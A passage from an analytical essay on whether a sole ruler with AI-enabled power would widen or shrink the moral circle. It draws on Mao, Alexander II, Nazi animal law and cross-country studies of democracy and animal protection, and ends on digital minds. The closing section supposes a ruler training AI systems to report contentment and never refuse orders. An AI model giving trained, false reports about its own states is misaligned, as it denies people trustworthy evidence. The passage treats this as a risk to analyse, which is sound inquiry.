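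Mao did get some honest advice. In July 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a letter criticising the Great Leap. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against people who shared his doubts, and the famine grew worse. Whether better information would have helped depends on whether Mao would have accepted it from a machine. He might have, since a machine would not have been a rival. But a ruler can order his AI to stop giving him bad news. Optimists think he would at least remember giving that order, which would make it harder for him to fool himself.

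Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* argues that a sole ruler would lack equals as well as facts. People who depend on him for everything will not press him hard to change his values. The essay suggests that most of the benefit of arguing about values would come from increasing the number of powerful people from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred. This estimate assumes that they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do, but a group that seized power together would probably be more alike.

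The essay also raises a problem for the claim that slight goodwill is enough. Suppose a powerful person values a unit of resources spent on animals at one thousandth of a unit spent on his favourite project. By himself, he will spend nothing on animals. But if 2,000 people like him agree to contribute one unit each, animals get 2,000 units, which each person values at 2,000 × 0.001, or 2 units. The deal benefits everyone in it if there are more than 1,000 of them, but a sole ruler has nobody to make it with.

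Whether this matters depends on what the ruler wants. If luxuries such as palaces would soon satisfy him, he will have plenty left for causes he cares about only slightly, but if he wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with monuments or copies of himself, he will never have anything to spare.

Sharing power among more people also raises the chance that one of them is exceptionally good. If one person in 10,000 would use power in nearly the best way, a sole ruler has a 0.01% chance of being that person, while a group of 10,000 has about a 63% chance of including at least one. A larger group is also more likely to include someone who would destroy everything. The essay's simple models put the ideal number between 10,000 and a million, though that range depends heavily on guesses about how common such people are. The essay's overall best guess is higher, partly because the models leave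 out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to win it.

### Alexander II and the serfs

Autocrats have sometimes widened the moral circle, or at least the circle of people with legal rights. In March 1861 Tsar Alexander II freed about 23 million privately owned serfs, who could then marry without a landowner's permission, own property and bring lawsuits. No parliament voted on the reform, and many nobles opposed it. The United States had elections and independent courts, yet about four million people were still enslaved there in 1861, and it took a civil war to free them.

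Alexander's reform freed the serfs but required them to pay for their land over 49 years, and many received smaller plots than they had farmed before. The reform also owed much to pressures that a sole controller would escape. Russia had just lost the Crimean War and needed a more modern army and economy. In 1856 Alexander told the Moscow nobility that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to end from below.

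Three years after the emancipation, his army completed its conquest of Circassia, in the north-west Caucasus, and drove hundreds of thousands of Circassians into the Ottoman Empire. A great many died of hunger and disease on the way. He had used the same unchecked power to give millions of Russians legal standing, so his generosity to one group did not predict how he would treat another.

### Hitler's animal protection law

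On 24 November 1933, ten months after Hitler became chancellor, his cabinet issued Germany's first nationwide animal protection law without a vote in parliament. Its opening section made it illegal "to torture an animal unnecessarily" (German History in Documents and Images, *Animal Protection Law*). The law also required a permit for experiments on animals. Germany kept it until 1972, and DRZE, a German bioethics centre, reports in *German Animal Welfare Act* that the law that replaced it kept essential provisions.

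By then the government had already dismissed most Jews from the civil service. In April 1933 it had also banned slaughter without stunning, which outlawed kosher slaughter in the name of animal welfare. Heinrich Himmler, a chief organiser of the Holocaust, later boasted that Germans were the only people with a "decent attitude" to animals. Deutschlandmuseum's *The first German animal welfare law* quotes this boast and his remark that it was a crime to worry about Russian "human animals" who collapsed from exhaustion during forced labour. In 1942 the government banned Jews from keeping pets, and many owners had to hand over healthy animals to be killed.

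The moral circle can grow to include some groups while it shrinks to exclude others. Concentrated power let the Nazis protect dogs as quickly as they excluded people, and their ideology ranked some animals above some humans. A sole controller's kindness to animals would therefore be poor evidence that he cared about human strangers.

In present-day America, concern for animals and concern for marginalized people tend to go together. Park and Valentino (2019), in *Animals Are People Too*, found that supporters of animal rights were also more likely to support gay people, racial minorities, undocumented immigrants and the poor. States with stronger protections for these groups also tended to have stronger animal laws. This pattern may reflect how American politics sorts people into camps, and a government can depart from it, as the Nazis did by protecting animals while persecuting people.

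### Do democracies protect animals better?

Most of the evidence on power and persecution is about humans, who can vote, strike and rebel. Because animals can do none of these things, sharing power among more people helps them only if some of those people care about them. A few researchers have checked whether animals fare better in democracies.

Holst and Martens, in *Determinants of Animal Protection Policy*, compared 48 countries using an advocacy group's A-to-G ratings of their laws and policies. Each extra point on the Polity scale of democracy (−10 to 10) raised a country's odds of a better rating by 44%. Doubling the number of animal protection organisations relative to a country's size raised the odds by 91%. Income had no significant effect.

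The model gives a complete autocracy an 89% chance of one of the two lowest ratings. But this prediction extrapolates beyond the data, since no country in the sample scored below −7 and only five scored −6 or lower. Applying it to a sole controller would extrapolate even further. Stricter laws also don't necessarily mean better treatment.

Zapp, Frank and Marques (2022), in *Animals in world society*, studied when 195 countries first mentioned animals in their constitutions or recognised them in law as beings with interests of their own. Adding democracy to their models made very little difference. Democracy also overlapped so much with ratification of human-rights treaties, another factor in the models, that the two were hard to separate. In the full model for constitutions, each additional treaty made a country about 2.3 times as likely to add animals in a given year, with a confidence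 interval from just above 1 to about 5. Autocrats can pass such laws without giving up much. For example, Azerbaijan is not a free country, but its civil code has stated since 2000 that animals are not property.

Even the better-rated democracies allow factory farming. Holst and Martens cite an estimate that 33 billion mammals and birds were being farmed worldwide in 2010. Humans already have almost absolute power over these animals and no reason to fear them, so farming is a partial test of the claim that secure power brings out people's goodwill. The result is discouraging. Park and Valentino cite polls in which 32% of Americans said animals deserve exactly the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation, but only about 2% were vegan. People who are mildly concerned about animals usually still eat meat because of its price and taste.

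Optimists reasonably answer that AI could make meat without animals so cheaply that even slight concern for animals would be enough reason to switch. If so, a sole controller might end factory farming within a few years, faster than any parliament could, but he might also never think about it. Most farm animals are already outside the moral circle, so their treatment can stay terrible without a hostile ideology or any moral contraction.

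### Digital minds

Digital minds are AI systems or simulated people that have experiences. Nobody knows whether AI systems can have experiences, and there is no direct historical evidence of how rulers would treat them if they did.

Most of the reasons for optimism about humans would not apply to AI systems. A sole controller might not need human labour, but he would depend completely on AI labour. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. If such systems could suffer, the ruler would have much the same motive for ignoring it as Leopold had in the Congo. He would also have a political motive, since his rule would depend on AI systems never refusing an order. He could train them to say that they were content, so their testimony would be weak evidence about whether they were suffering.

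A democracy would face some of the same temptation, because its voters would also benefit from the systems' work. But people who thought the systems were suffering could publish evidence, organise and try to win an election, as animal protection groups do now. Under a sole controller, they would have to persuade the controller, who would have the most to lose by agreeing.
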